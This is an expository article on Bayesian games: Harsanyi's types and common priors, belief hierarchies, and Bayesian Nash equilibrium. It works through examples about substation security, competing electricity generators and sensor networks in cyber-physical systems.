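# Bayesian games and their use in cyber-physical systems

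## Private information and why engineered systems produce it

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model in which several parties make choices that affect one another, and at least one knows something relevant that the others do not. This private information might be a firm's costs or an intruder's target. The economist John Harsanyi set out the general model in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). Economists used it to study markets, and engineers later applied it to power grids, sensor networks and other systems in which computers monitor and control physical equipment.

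### Games and equilibrium

Harsanyi's Nobel lecture, *Games with incomplete information*, described game theory as a theory of rational behaviour for people who must choose their moves by guessing at the countermoves of others. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering*, a tutorial by Chremos and Malikopoulos (2022), defines a game by a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player. The payoff function assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. That number can represent profit, minutes of travel time saved or damage avoided, as long as the player prefers more of it to less.

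A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation in which the player might have to move. If all players move once and simultaneously, a strategy is just an action.

For example, an electricity company might have two substations and one security team, and face an attacker who can strike only one site. The northern substation serves more customers, so the company loses 4 if the attacker strikes it while it is unguarded, and 2 if the attacker strikes an unguarded southern substation. The attacker gains whatever the company loses, and a strike on a guarded site achieves nothing. Each cell below gives the company's payoff first and the attacker's second.

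| | Attacker strikes North | Attacker strikes South |
|---|---|---|
| **Company guards North** | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
| **Company guards South** | −4, 4 | 0, 0 |

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against some particular choice by the others. If the company guards North, the attacker's best response is to strike South. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player is making a best response to the rest, so that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Writing $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff, $s_i^*$ for its equilibrium strategy and $s_{-i}^*$ for everyone else's, the condition is

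$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i$.

No single cell of the table meets this condition. If the company guards North, the attacker prefers to strike South. The company would then rather guard South, which makes the attacker prefer North again. The players can meet the condition with mixed strategies, in which a player picks among its actions at random with chosen probabilities. A pure strategy is an action chosen with certainty. When players randomise, they compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

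Suppose the company guards North with probability $p$. A strike on North then earns the attacker $4(1-p)$ on average, and a strike on South earns $2p$. The two are equal at $p = 2/3$, where the attacker has no reason to favour either site. The same calculation from the company's side shows that the attacker must strike North with probability 1/3. These two mixed strategies form the game's only equilibrium, and the company loses 4/3 on average. The attacker strikes the less valuable site more often because the company guards the valuable one more often.

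Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium of this kind. Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, credits the idea of mutual best response with extending the theory from two-person zero-sum games to economic problems in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) reports a continuing dispute over whether players using mixed strategies really randomise or whether the probabilities describe their opponents' uncertainty about them. The first reading fits a computer-controlled device easily, since a programmer can build in a random number generator.

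The calculation assumes that the players are rational and intelligent, two assumptions that *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes as common to almost all of game theory. A rational player pursues its own payoff. Chremos and Malikopoulos define an intelligent player as one that knows everything about the game and can draw any inference from it. Private information violates this second assumption.

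### Incomplete and imperfect information

The company calculated its probability of 2/3 from the attacker's payoffs. Suppose the attacker instead gains 8 from hitting the southern site, perhaps because a particular factory draws its power there, while the company still loses only 2. The attacker is now indifferent when $4(1-p) = 8p$, which gives $p = 1/3$. If the company keeps to 2/3, the attacker will strike South every time, so the old pair of strategies is no longer an equilibrium. A company that does not know which attacker it faces cannot fill in the payoff table, so it cannot compute a Nash equilibrium.

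Harsanyi called this incomplete information, meaning that some players lack full knowledge of the rules of the game, where the rules include the payoffs, the actions open to each player and what each player has learned. He warned in a footnote against confusing it with imperfect information, where the players know the rules but have not seen all the earlier moves, including chance moves such as the deal of the cards. Poker has imperfect information because players cannot see each other's hands but do know the deck and how hands rank. The substation game in its original form also has imperfect information, since neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. By 1967, game theorists had studied games with imperfect information at length but had barely studied those with incomplete information. Harsanyi thought this a major deficiency because participants in real economic, political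 and military contests often lack full knowledge of the rules.

Engineers do not always distinguish the terms so strictly. Chremos and Malikopoulos, for instance, say a game has imperfect information if a player lacks some information about it, such as the other players' strategies.

Harsanyi traced incomplete information to three gaps in a player's knowledge. A player may not know what physical result a set of actions will produce, how much the other players value that result, or which actions the others have available. The same gap can fall into different categories depending on how the modeller describes the situation. An army that does not know how many guns its enemy owns can treat "fire half the guns" as a known action with an unknown effect, or "fire a thousand guns" as an action the enemy may be unable to take. Harsanyi then reduced all three gaps to uncertainty about payoffs. For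 the analysis, saying that a player cannot take an action is equivalent to saying that the action would give that player a payoff so low that it would never choose it. A modeller can therefore use the same framework for an attacker who lacks the tools to reach a substation and one who has no interest in reaching it.

### Bayes' rule

A player who lacks a fact can still hold probabilities about it and revise them as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the revision. For a hypothesis $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

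$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

The left side is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. On the right, $P(H)$ is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and $P(E)$ is the overall probability of seeing the evidence.

Gul illustrates the reasoning with two gamblers and a fair die that lands in another room. They can bet on High (4, 5 or 6) or Low (1, 2 or 3). Before they bet, the first gambler learns whether the number is odd or even, and the second learns whether it is prime (2, 3 or 5). Suppose the first learns that the number is even. The probability of High was initially 1/2, two of the three High numbers are even, and half of all the numbers are even. Her new probability for High is therefore (2/3 × 1/2) ÷ 1/2 = 2/3.

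Her private information also gives her probabilities about the other gambler's probabilities. Of the three even numbers, only 2 is prime, so there is a 1/3 chance that he has heard "prime". In that case he gives High a probability of 1/3, because 5 is the only prime for which High wins. There is a 2/3 chance that he has heard "not prime" and gives High a probability of 2/3. If she then saw him bet on Low, she would conclude that the number was prime as well as even, and therefore 2, so she would bet on Low too, even though her own information had favoured High.

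### Who knows what in a cyber-physical system

The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US standards agency NIST, defines these systems as smart systems that include "engineered interacting networks of physical and computational components". Its examples include smart manufacturing, energy supply, traffic management and medical devices. NIST has also used a wider definition on its programme website that counts humans among the components. This definition suits game theory better because many of the players are people. *A Survey of Cyber-Physical Systems From a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (Tushar, Yuen and colleagues, 2023) adds homes, business and agriculture to the list and finds that researchers already use game theory extensively across the field.

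Private information arises in these systems partly because they have many owners. In an electricity market, the sellers are generating companies. Each knows what it pays for fuel and what condition its turbines are in, while its rivals can only estimate both. *Revisiting Game-Theoretic Control in Socio-Technical Networks* (Zhu and Başar, 2024) treats consumers, generators and grid operators as independent agents with their own objectives, and notes that some households now both buy and sell power. In an agricultural supply chain, the players are farmers and the firms that buy from them. A farmer who has walked the field has a better idea of the harvest than the buyer, though the buyer may know more about what shoppers will want in the autumn.

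Security problems add players who hide information on purpose. An attacker on a power grid or a factory knows whether it wants ransom, espionage or physical damage. The defender, usually the operating company and the automated defences it has installed, does not know the attacker's goal but does know which of its own machines are decoys. In a sensor network, most of the players are small devices that measure, say, temperature or voltage and pass the readings on according to a program. An intruder who controls one device decides what it transmits. The other devices receive only the messages, so they have to weigh each reading with no way to tell whether it comes from an uncompromised sensor or from the intruder.

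The other source of private information is physical layout. *Noncooperative Game in Multi-controller System under Delayed and Asymmetric Information* (2026) points out that many decentralised systems do not fit the usual assumption of shared observations, since each controller has its own sensors and communication links. Measurements can also arrive late and with noise. These gaps occur just as often when all the controllers serve one goal, and they lead to a game only when the parties holding the information want different things.

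Asking agents for their private information may not reveal it. Leonid Hurwicz argued, as Chremos and Malikopoulos summarise, that a rational and intelligent agent will not report its private information truthfully unless it benefits from doing so. A generating company that overstates its costs may push up the price it receives, and an intruder is unlikely to identify its own false readings. Mechanism design, the field Hurwicz founded, looks for rules that make truthful reporting benefit self-interested participants. Such rules depend on predictions of how participants will behave, which Bayesian games provide.

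When a system includes both people and devices, their payoffs have different origins. A company or a farmer already has interests, which the modeller has to estimate and may get wrong, whereas a device has only the payoffs an engineer gives it. The method in *Distributed control and game design* (2019) relies on this. It treats the agents as purely programmable machines and assigns each a payoff function, chosen so that the system as a whole does what the designer wants when every machine maximises its own payoff. Zhu and Başar make the same distinction, using incentives and information to influence people and protocols to direct machines.

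An equilibrium is a forecast when the players are people, and it fails if they do not reason as the model assumes. For programmed devices, it is closer to a specification, which fails if the engineer has chosen the payoffs badly or if somebody else reprograms the device. Many cyber-physical systems contain both kinds of player. Zhu and Başar also allow for artificial adversaries, which a designer invents to measure how well a network would withstand a real one.

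### The regress of expectations

The two gamblers could work out each other's beliefs because both knew that the die was fair and what each would be told. Competing companies rarely share that kind of knowledge. Harsanyi's example was two firms setting prices, each with only a rough idea of the other's costs and financial resources, and unsure how much the other knew about its own.

The first firm's best price depends on what the second will charge, which depends on the second firm's costs. Harsanyi called the first firm's belief about those costs, or strictly about the resulting payoffs, a first-order expectation. But the second firm's price also depends on what it believes about the first firm's costs, so the first firm needs a belief about that belief, which is a second-order expectation. Because the second firm reasons in the same way, the first must also consider what the second thinks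 the first believes about the second's costs, and the sequence has no natural end. A modeller who stops at any level has to assume something about the level above.

The first-order expectation is a probability distribution over the rival's possible payoff functions. The second-order expectation is a distribution over such distributions, and each further order adds another layer. The number of expectations also grows quickly. With $n$ players, each has to form $n-1$ first-order expectations and $(n-1)^2$ second-order ones, which in a market of ten generating companies means 9 and 81 per company. The mathematician Robert Aumann had shown that one could define such distributions rigorously. Harsanyi accepted this but still thought any model built on them would be extremely cumbersome.

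Before Harsanyi's work, as Gul recounts, economists mostly either left uncertainty out or assumed that everyone shared the same view of it. They could easily imagine one person knowing more than another, but they had no coherent way to write down "what 2 knew about what 1 knows" and all the levels of knowledge above it. Harsanyi proposed deriving every level from a single probability distribution that all the players know.

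## Types, priors and beliefs

In Harsanyi's model, a lottery takes place before anyone moves, and the distribution gives the probabilities of its outcomes. For the two price-setting firms, the lottery has four random events. Two of them determine the firms' payoff functions by fixing each firm's costs and financial resources. The other two fix how much each firm learns about its rival. Both firms know the joint probabilities of all four events, but each sees only the two outcomes that concern itself before they set their prices.

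A player's type is everything it learns from the lottery. In Harsanyi's example, a firm's type includes both its own costs and what it knows about its rival. Two versions of a firm with identical costs are therefore different types if only one has paid an analyst to study the rival.

Both firms now know the rules, but neither has seen all of an earlier chance move. Harsanyi thus replaced a game of incomplete information with one of complete but imperfect information, which the standard methods of game theory could handle.

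The real firms never took part in a lottery, so modelling their situation as one needs justification. Harsanyi assumed that a player who gives an event a 30 per cent chance acts as it would if a known random device produced the event 30 per cent of the time. If the lottery game has the same actions, types and payoffs as the real situation, and the odds facing each type match that type's actual beliefs, then each player faces the same decision in both games. Harsanyi called such games Bayes-equivalent and postulated that players would behave identically in them.

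He also offered a more realistic picture, in which some social process draws each firm from a population of possible firms that differ in costs, resources and ways of gathering information. An outside observer who had all the players' common knowledge but none of their private information would see the situation this way.

### The formal model

A Bayesian game with a common prior consists of

- a set of players $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$;
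- a set of actions $A_i$ for each player $i$;
- a set of types $T_i$ for each player $i$;
- a prior $p$, which gives a probability to every combination of types $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$;
- a payoff function $u_i(a, t)$ for each player $i$, which depends on everyone's actions $a$ and may depend on everyone's types.

In a Bayesian game, a strategy is a function $s_i$ that assigns an action to every type the player might have. A firm with two possible cost levels needs a price for each, even though it will charge only one, because its rival does not know which cost level the firm has.

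*Bayesian Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Manea, adds payoff parameters that may be unknown to every player, such as next week's weather. Harsanyi removed these by replacing each player's payoff with the payoff that player expects, given its own beliefs about the parameters.

Once player $i$ learns its type, it applies Bayes' rule to the prior. Writing $t_{-i}$ for the types of all the other players, its belief is

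$$p(t_{-i} \mid t_i) = \frac{p(t_i, t_{-i})}{\sum_{t'_{-i}} p(t_i, t'_{-i})}.$$

The numerator is the prior probability of one combination of types. The denominator is the sum of the prior probabilities of all combinations in which player $i$ has the type it has observed.

Suppose both firms generate electricity from gas, so that a rise in the price of gas tends to push up the costs of both. They might have this prior:

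| | Firm 2 has low costs | Firm 2 has high costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 has low costs** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Firm 1 has high costs** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Before firm 1 learns its own costs, it believes its rival has low costs with probability 0.6. If its own costs turn out to be low, only the top row remains possible, and the probability rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If its own costs are high, the probability falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. Firm 1 can learn about its rival from its own costs alone because the types are correlated. If the types were independent, every type of firm 1 would hold the same belief about its rival. Harsanyi noted that types will not in general be independent, so the lottery has to pick the whole combination of types at once.

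The same table gives the second-order expectations. A low-cost firm 2 thinks there is a 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3 chance that firm 1 has low costs, and a high-cost firm 2 thinks the chance is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 1/4. A low-cost firm 1 therefore thinks there is a 0.8 chance that firm 2 puts the probability at 2/3 and a 0.2 chance that firm 2 puts it at 1/4. Firm 2 can do the same calculation about firm 1, and both can continue through every level of the regress using only the four numbers in the table.

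### Ex ante, interim and ex post

Game theorists distinguish three stages at which to evaluate a strategy. Ex ante means before a player knows its own type, interim means after it has learned its own type but not the others', and ex post means after all the types are known.

Suppose firm 1 will win a contract worth 10 if firm 2 has high costs, and nothing otherwise. Ex ante, firm 1's expected value is 0.4 × 10 = 4. At the interim stage, it is 2 if firm 1 has low costs and 6 if it has high costs. The value is higher for a high-cost firm because whatever raised its costs has probably raised its rival's too. Ex post, the value is either 10 or 0.

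Players choose their actions at the interim stage. Harsanyi admitted that his lottery implies an unrealistic earlier moment when each player exists but does not yet know its own attributes. A company, for example, never exists without knowing its own finances. The moment is realistic for a programmed sensor, however, because an engineer writes its strategy before the sensor has measured anything.

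### Private and interdependent values

The gas firms have private values. Once both have set their prices, firm 1's profit depends on its own costs but not on firm 2's. Firm 2's costs matter to firm 1 only because they affect the price firm 2 will choose. In symbols, $u_i(a, t)$ reduces to $u_i(a, t_i)$.

Values are interdependent when one player's type affects another's payoff even with every action held fixed. A grain buyer who has agreed on a price with a farmer makes less money if the grain is damp, and the farmer may already know that it is. The farmer's information then helps determine the buyer's payoff as well as what the farmer will do.

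Types can be correlated whether or not a player's payoff depends on other players' types. The gas firms have correlated types and private values. The farmer's knowledge of the crop might be statistically independent of the buyer's knowledge of demand, but the buyer's payoff would still depend on both. Harsanyi's model allows all these cases because every player's type can enter every payoff function.

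### Whether types can represent every belief

A belief hierarchy is a player's infinite sequence of expectations, starting from the first order. Every type in Harsanyi's model generates such a hierarchy, as in the cost table. But real players might hold hierarchies that no set of types could generate, and then the model would not cover every situation.

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir closed this gap in 1985. Their theorem applies to coherent hierarchies, in which the levels agree with one another. A firm's hierarchy would be incoherent if the firm gave its rival a 0.8 chance of low costs at the first level but only a 0.5 chance at the second, after adding up the probabilities over everything the rival might believe. The player must also be certain that the others are coherent, certain that the others are certain of this, and so on.

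Writing $\Theta$ for the unknown facts, $H_i$ for the set of player $i$'s hierarchies that meet these conditions, and $\Delta(X)$ for the set of probability distributions over $X$, the result is

$$H_i \cong \Delta(\Theta \times H_{-i}).$$

The symbol $\cong$ means that the two sides match one for one, and that hierarchies close together on one side correspond to distributions close together on the other. Each hierarchy therefore corresponds to one probability distribution over the facts and the other players' hierarchies. A type works the same way, so the hierarchies can serve as types. Mertens and Zamir proved this under a mathematical restriction on the set of unknown facts, and Manea presents a version by Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel (1993) under a different restriction. The resulting universal type space contains every coherent way of being uncertain.

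In this sense Harsanyi's use of types loses no generality. Applied models do lose some, because they usually give each player only a few types and so exclude most of the universal type space. Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, as Manea presents it, shows that the higher levels of belief they simplify can matter a great deal. Two players each choose between a joint action and staying put, which gives a payoff of 0. In good conditions, each player gains 2/5 if both take the joint action, but a player who acts alone loses 3/5. In bad conditions, acting always brings a loss. The two conditions are equally likely, and only player 1 learns which holds. If conditions are good, player 1 sends a message, player 2 confirms it, player 1 confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message is lost. Each message has a 1/2 chance of being lost.

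A player 2 who receives nothing gives bad conditions a probability of 2/3 and stays put. A player 1 who has sent the first message and heard nothing back gives a probability of 2/3 to the message having been lost and 1/3 to the reply having been lost, so player 2 is probably staying put. Acting is worthwhile only if the other player joins in with a probability of at least 3/5, so player 1 stays put too. The same reasoning applies after the second message and every later one. After ten confirmations, both players are sure that conditions are good, and sure through many levels that the other is sure, but they still do nothing. Joint action could be rational if the good conditions were common knowledge, meaning that the certainty continued through every level.

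The theorem also concerns beliefs alone, and a modeller can get every level of belief right and still predict the wrong action. Manea gives an example in which a player can take a sure 0.6 or a gamble that pays 1 if the opponent's move matches an unknown state, which has two equally likely values. If neither player has information about the state, the gamble wins half the time and the player should decline it. In a second version, each player sees a private signal that is uninformative by itself, but the two signals together make one state more likely. Everyone still gives each state a probability of 1/2, and everyone knows this, so the belief hierarchies are unchanged. Yet if the opponent's move depends on its signal, the gamble can win two thirds of the time for one type of player, who should accept it.

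### The common prior

Neither the Mertens–Zamir theorem nor Harsanyi's first description of a game with incomplete information requires the players' beliefs to come from one prior. Harsanyi's description gave each player a separate rule for turning its type into beliefs, and he replaced these rules with a single distribution only in the lottery game. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), he called a game consistent if some single distribution yields all the players' beliefs, and inconsistent otherwise.

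The gas firm example shows how strict the consistency requirement is. A low-cost firm 1 believes that firm 2 has low costs with probability 0.8, and a high-cost firm 1 believes this with probability 0.4. A high-cost firm 2 believes that firm 1 has low costs with probability 1/4. Only the table above fits these three beliefs, so a low-cost firm 2 must believe that firm 1 has low costs with probability 2/3. If its belief were 1/2 instead, no table would fit and the game would be inconsistent, even though each belief is reasonable by itself.

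Harsanyi proved that when a common distribution exists it is essentially unique, so if two distributions fit the beliefs, the modeller can use either without affecting the analysis. He recommended using a consistent model unless there were special reasons not to in a given situation.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gave a fuller defence of common priors. He asked why economists let tastes vary between people but not prior probabilities, when the standard theory of individual choice derives both separately for each decision maker. He answered that tastes are inherently personal, whereas people can sensibly aim for unbiased probabilities, ask experts for them, and criticise one another for wishful thinking. In his view, people with different information may reasonably hold different probabilities, but those who have always received the same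 information have no rational basis for doing so.

Aumann also gave a practical reason for assuming a common prior. Without one, he argued, the theory permits almost any outcome and can hide the conflict between the players. In his example, two players each have a safe action and two risky ones, and whatever one wins the other loses. If both play safe, the first player wins 1, which is the only outcome under ordinary theory. If both take a risk, the first player wins 9 when their choices match and loses 9 when they differ. If the first player believes that their choices match two thirds of the time, and the second believes that they differ two thirds of the time, each expects to win 3 and neither wants to play safe.

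### Objections and replies

Critics took one of their main arguments from an earlier theorem of Aumann's. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. The gamblers with the die show why. If the one who heard "even" and the one who heard "prime" announce their probabilities for High, each can work out what the other heard and conclude that the die landed on 2. Both then give High a probability of 0.

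People who appear rational disagree openly and persistently. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, points to financial markets, where traders on opposite sides of a deal often disagree about what an asset will earn. Under a common prior, each trader would treat the other's willingness to trade as information about the asset, and trade based purely on such differences of opinion should not occur.

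A defender of the common prior assumption can reply that open disagreement violates the theorem only when the probabilities are common knowledge, which is a far stronger condition than two people having stated their views. The assumption is also very hard to refute from a limited set of beliefs. If the players' priors rule out the same possibilities, a modeller can build another game that has a common prior and reproduces their beliefs up to any chosen finite level.

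Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, took up Aumann's question about tastes and probabilities. According to Hédoin, Morris found most of the usual justifications for a common prior pragmatic, such as the fear that economists could explain anything by choosing suitable priors. Hédoin adds that economists could equally explain anything by choosing suitable tastes, which they already allow to differ. In later slides, *Trade and Information*, Morris treats the common prior as a meaningful assumption if players really did start with identical beliefs and then received private signals, but says it does not follow from what economists normally mean by rationality.

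Shared experience might give people a common prior in practice. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, call this the most common justification for assuming one, and test it with a model in which two people with different priors watch the same endless series of signals. Earlier results supporting the justification assumed that people are certain how to interpret the signals. Two grid operators who disagree about whether a meter is faulty do not meet that condition, and the same reading can make their conclusions differ more.

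In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Gul questioned what the prior is supposed to describe. He argued that if types merely record the players' current beliefs, there was never an earlier stage, and an assumption about beliefs at that stage has no meaning. If the earlier stage did happen, he argued, Bayesian rationality does not require the players to have held the same beliefs then. Gul also objected that Aumann's players must hold prior probabilities about their own future choices. Harsanyi's prior covers only types, so this last objection does not apply to it, but the others do.

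A result about betting answers part of the objection, because it gives the common prior a meaning in terms of present beliefs alone. Take the inconsistent gas firms, where a low-cost firm 2 gives firm 1 a 1/2 chance of low costs. Let firm 2 pay firm 1 these amounts, with a minus sign for payments in the other direction:

| | Firm 2 has low costs | Firm 2 has high costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 has low costs** | 4 | −14 |
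| **Firm 1 has high costs** | −5 | 4 |

A low-cost firm 1 expects to gain 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 14 = 0.4 from the bet, as does a high-cost firm 1, and both types of firm 2 expect to gain 0.5. Every type therefore wants the bet, although it only moves money from one firm to the other. This could not happen under a common prior, because the expected payment from firm 2 to firm 1 would have to be positive when averaged over firm 1's types and negative when averaged over firm 2's. Conversely, economists have proved that if a game with finitely many types has no common prior, some bet of this kind always exists.

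This makes the assumption intelligible without an earlier stage, but it does not make it true. According to Hédoin, Aumann replied to Gul that the earlier stage may be hypothetical. Aumann derived a common prior from two axioms: people with the same information hold the same probabilities, and they update by Bayes' rule. Hédoin objects that the first axiom does little more than restate the common prior assumption, which seems right. Dekel and Gul add in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that even good reasons to assume players share a model of the situation are not reasons to assume they have a prior over it.

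Hanson (2006) argued that two Bayesians cannot hold different priors if they agree closely enough on how each of them came to have its prior. Sensors in a network easily meet this condition if an engineer loads the same probabilities into all of them, and they also go through an actual stage before receiving private information. The argument gives much less support to assuming a common prior for a utility company and an intruder, who have no common designer and may have learned about the system in entirely different ways.

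### Playing without a common prior

Harsanyi's theory still applies when beliefs are inconsistent. He calls some inconsistencies spurious because they arise from private information that the modeller has left out of the types. If firm 2 has read a market report that firm 1 does not know about, firm 2's seemingly inconsistent belief may fit a common distribution once each type also includes whether the firm has read the report.

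To handle genuine inconsistencies, he used a construction suggested by the economist Reinhard Selten. The game treats the low-cost and high-cost versions of firm 1 as separate players, and does the same for firm 2. All four players choose their prices, and a lottery then selects one version of each firm to trade. When there is a common prior, this four-player game is equivalent to the original two-player one. Each version knows its own type from the start, so the construction also avoids the fictitious moment of ignorance. Each version can also use its own probabilities for which rival it will meet, whether or not they fit a single table.

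An equilibrium can be defined even when players' beliefs do not come from a common prior, because each player type needs only its own beliefs to calculate a best response. Aumann observed in 1987 that this case had attracted little interest, apparently because economists thought its results were too inconclusive to use. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes that view, arguing that some outcomes can be ruled out even without a common prior.

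## Bayesian Nash equilibrium

A player type that has beliefs about the others still needs a prediction of what each of their types will do. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every player predicts the others' strategies correctly and every type chooses a best response to them. Writing $s_i(t_i)$ for the action that player $i$'s strategy assigns to type $t_i$, the condition is

$$\sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\, u_i\big(s_i(t_i), s_{-i}(t_{-i}), t\big) \;\ge\; \sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\, u_i\big(a_i, s_{-i}(t_{-i}), t\big)$$

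for every player $i$, every type $t_i$ and every alternative action $a_i$. The left side is what the type expects to earn from its equilibrium action, and the right side is what it expects from switching to $a_i$. A correct prediction of a rival's strategy still leaves its action uncertain. A firm may know what its rival would produce at each cost level without knowing which cost level the rival has.

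This is the interim form of the definition. In the ex ante form, a player's whole strategy must maximise

$$\sum_{t} p(t)\, u_i(s(t), t) = \sum_{t_i} p(t_i) \left[ \sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\, u_i(s(t), t) \right].$$

The bracket contains the interim payoff of one type, which depends on the player's own strategy only through the action assigned to that type. The player can therefore maximise it separately for each type. If a type with probability 0.1 could gain 5 by switching actions, the switch would raise the ex ante payoff by 0.5. A strategy that maximises the ex ante payoff must therefore be optimal for every type with positive probability.

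The ex ante and interim forms can differ for types with probability zero, because a poor action by such a type does not change the ex ante expected payoff. When types vary continuously, every type has probability zero, so the ex ante form admits many spurious equilibria. Manea prefers the interim form for this reason. With finitely many possible types, the two forms are equivalent, so the same equilibrium condition applies to an engineer who programs a sensor in advance and a firm that decides after learning its costs.

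### Two generators with one private cost

Suppose two generating firms sell outputs $q_1$ and $q_2$ into a market where the price is $100 - q_1 - q_2$. Firm 1 pays 20 for each unit it produces, and both firms know this. Firm 2 pays either 10 or 30 with equal probability, and only firm 2 knows which. The firms choose their outputs simultaneously. In real electricity markets, sellers often submit a supply function, a schedule of output at each price, but this example uses single quantities to keep the algebra short.

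If firm 2 has cost $c$, its profit is $q_2(100 - q_1 - q_2 - c)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $q_2$ to zero gives its best response,

$$q_2(c) = \frac{100 - q_1 - c}{2},$$

which is $(90 - q_1)/2$ for the low-cost type and $(70 - q_1)/2$ for the high-cost type. Firm 1 does not know which of these outputs it will face. Its profit falls in direct proportion to firm 2's output, so it needs only the average of the two, $(80 - q_1)/2$. Firm 1's own best response is $q_1 = (80 - E[q_2])/2$, where $E[q_2]$ is that average. Substituting gives

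$$q_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(80 - \frac{80 - q_1}{2}\right) = 20 + \frac{q_1}{4},$$

so $q_1 = 80/3$, or about 26.67. Firm 2 then produces 31.67 if its cost is 10 and 21.67 if its cost is 30.

If both firms knew firm 2's cost, each cost level would give an ordinary game with its own Nash equilibrium.

| | Cost private to firm 2 | Cost known to both |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's output if firm 2's cost is 10 | 26.67 | 23.33 |
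| Firm 1's output if firm 2's cost is 30 | 26.67 | 30.00 |
| Firm 2's output if its cost is 10 | 31.67 | 33.33 |
| Firm 2's output if its cost is 30 | 21.67 | 20.00 |
| Price if firm 2's cost is 10 | 41.67 | 43.33 |
| Price if firm 2's cost is 30 | 51.67 | 50.00 |

Firm 2's output varies less with its cost when that cost is private, because firm 1 cannot adapt to the rival it faces. With full information, firm 1 would produce 23.33 against a low-cost rival. Without it, firm 1 produces 3.33 more, which lowers the price, and the low-cost firm 2 responds by cutting its own output by half as much, from 33.33 to 31.67. The high-cost firm 2 benefits because firm 1 produces less than the 30 it would choose if it knew its rival's cost, which lets firm 2 sell 1.67 more than it would under full information.

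If firm 2 has a low cost, it earns about 1,003 when that cost is private and 1,111 when it is known. If it has a high cost, it earns 469 when that cost is private and 400 when it is known. A low-cost generator would therefore like to prove that its cost is low. Announcing it would not work, because a high-cost generator would also gain if it made the same announcement and firm 1 believed it.

### When an equilibrium exists

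Harsanyi proved that every Bayesian game with finitely many players, actions and types has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. The proof treats each type as a separate player, which turns the Bayesian game into an ordinary finite game to which Nash's theorem applies.

The generators can choose any output from a continuous range, so Harsanyi's theorem does not cover them. Under a theorem given by Manea, which does, an equilibrium in pure strategies exists if there are finitely many types, each player chooses from a closed and bounded range, and payoffs are continuous and concave in the player's own action. Concavity here means that each extra unit of output adds less profit than the one before.

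Private information can also be continuous, such as a cost, a wind speed or a voltage. *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* (Milgrom and Weber, 1985) gives the standard existence result for this case. It requires continuous payoffs, suitably bounded action sets and absolute continuity of information. The last condition means that if a set of type combinations has probability zero when each player's type is drawn independently from its marginal distribution, it must also have probability zero under the true prior.

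Independent types meet this condition, as do correlated costs with an ordinary joint density. Two controllers that both read the exact frequency of a power grid violate it, because their readings always match, while two independent draws from a continuous range match with probability zero. The condition holds again if each meter adds its own continuous noise, or if the meters round to a fixed number of digits.

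Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, extend the result to players whose beliefs do not fit a single prior. They look for a set of independent distributions that gives positive probability to everything any type considers possible. They then build a substitute game that uses those distributions as the common prior and adjusts the payoffs to compensate for the change in beliefs. If the substitute game has an equilibrium, so does the original. Their definition requires every type to choose optimally, whereas common-prior models often drop this requirement for a set of types with probability zero. Without a common prior, the players have no agreed probabilities for identifying such a set.

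The Milgrom–Weber condition of absolute continuity is sufficient for existence but not necessary. *Bayesian games with nested information* (2024) studies games whose players can be ranked so that each knows everything the players below it know. If the action sets are finite and payoffs are not too extreme, then for any small amount, such a game has a strategy profile from which no player can gain more than that amount by deviating. This holds even in some games that fail the Milgrom–Weber condition.

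### Equilibria in increasing strategies

An existence theorem that allows mixed strategies gives little idea of what the equilibrium looks like. Economists studying markets and auctions usually want an equilibrium with a simpler form, such as one in which lower-cost generators produce more. *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games* (Athey, 2001) gives conditions under which such an equilibrium exists.

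Her single-crossing condition concerns one player's response to opponents whose actions rise with their types. If a low type of that player prefers a higher action to a lower one, every higher type must prefer it too. For generators, a higher type can mean a lower cost. When costs are independent, the condition holds because a lower cost raises a generator's profit from an extra unit without changing what it expects its rivals to produce. When costs are correlated, a generator with cheap gas can infer that its rivals also have cheap gas and will produce more. The condition could fail if this expected increase in rivals' output reduced the profit from an extra unit by more than the generator's own cost saving raised it.

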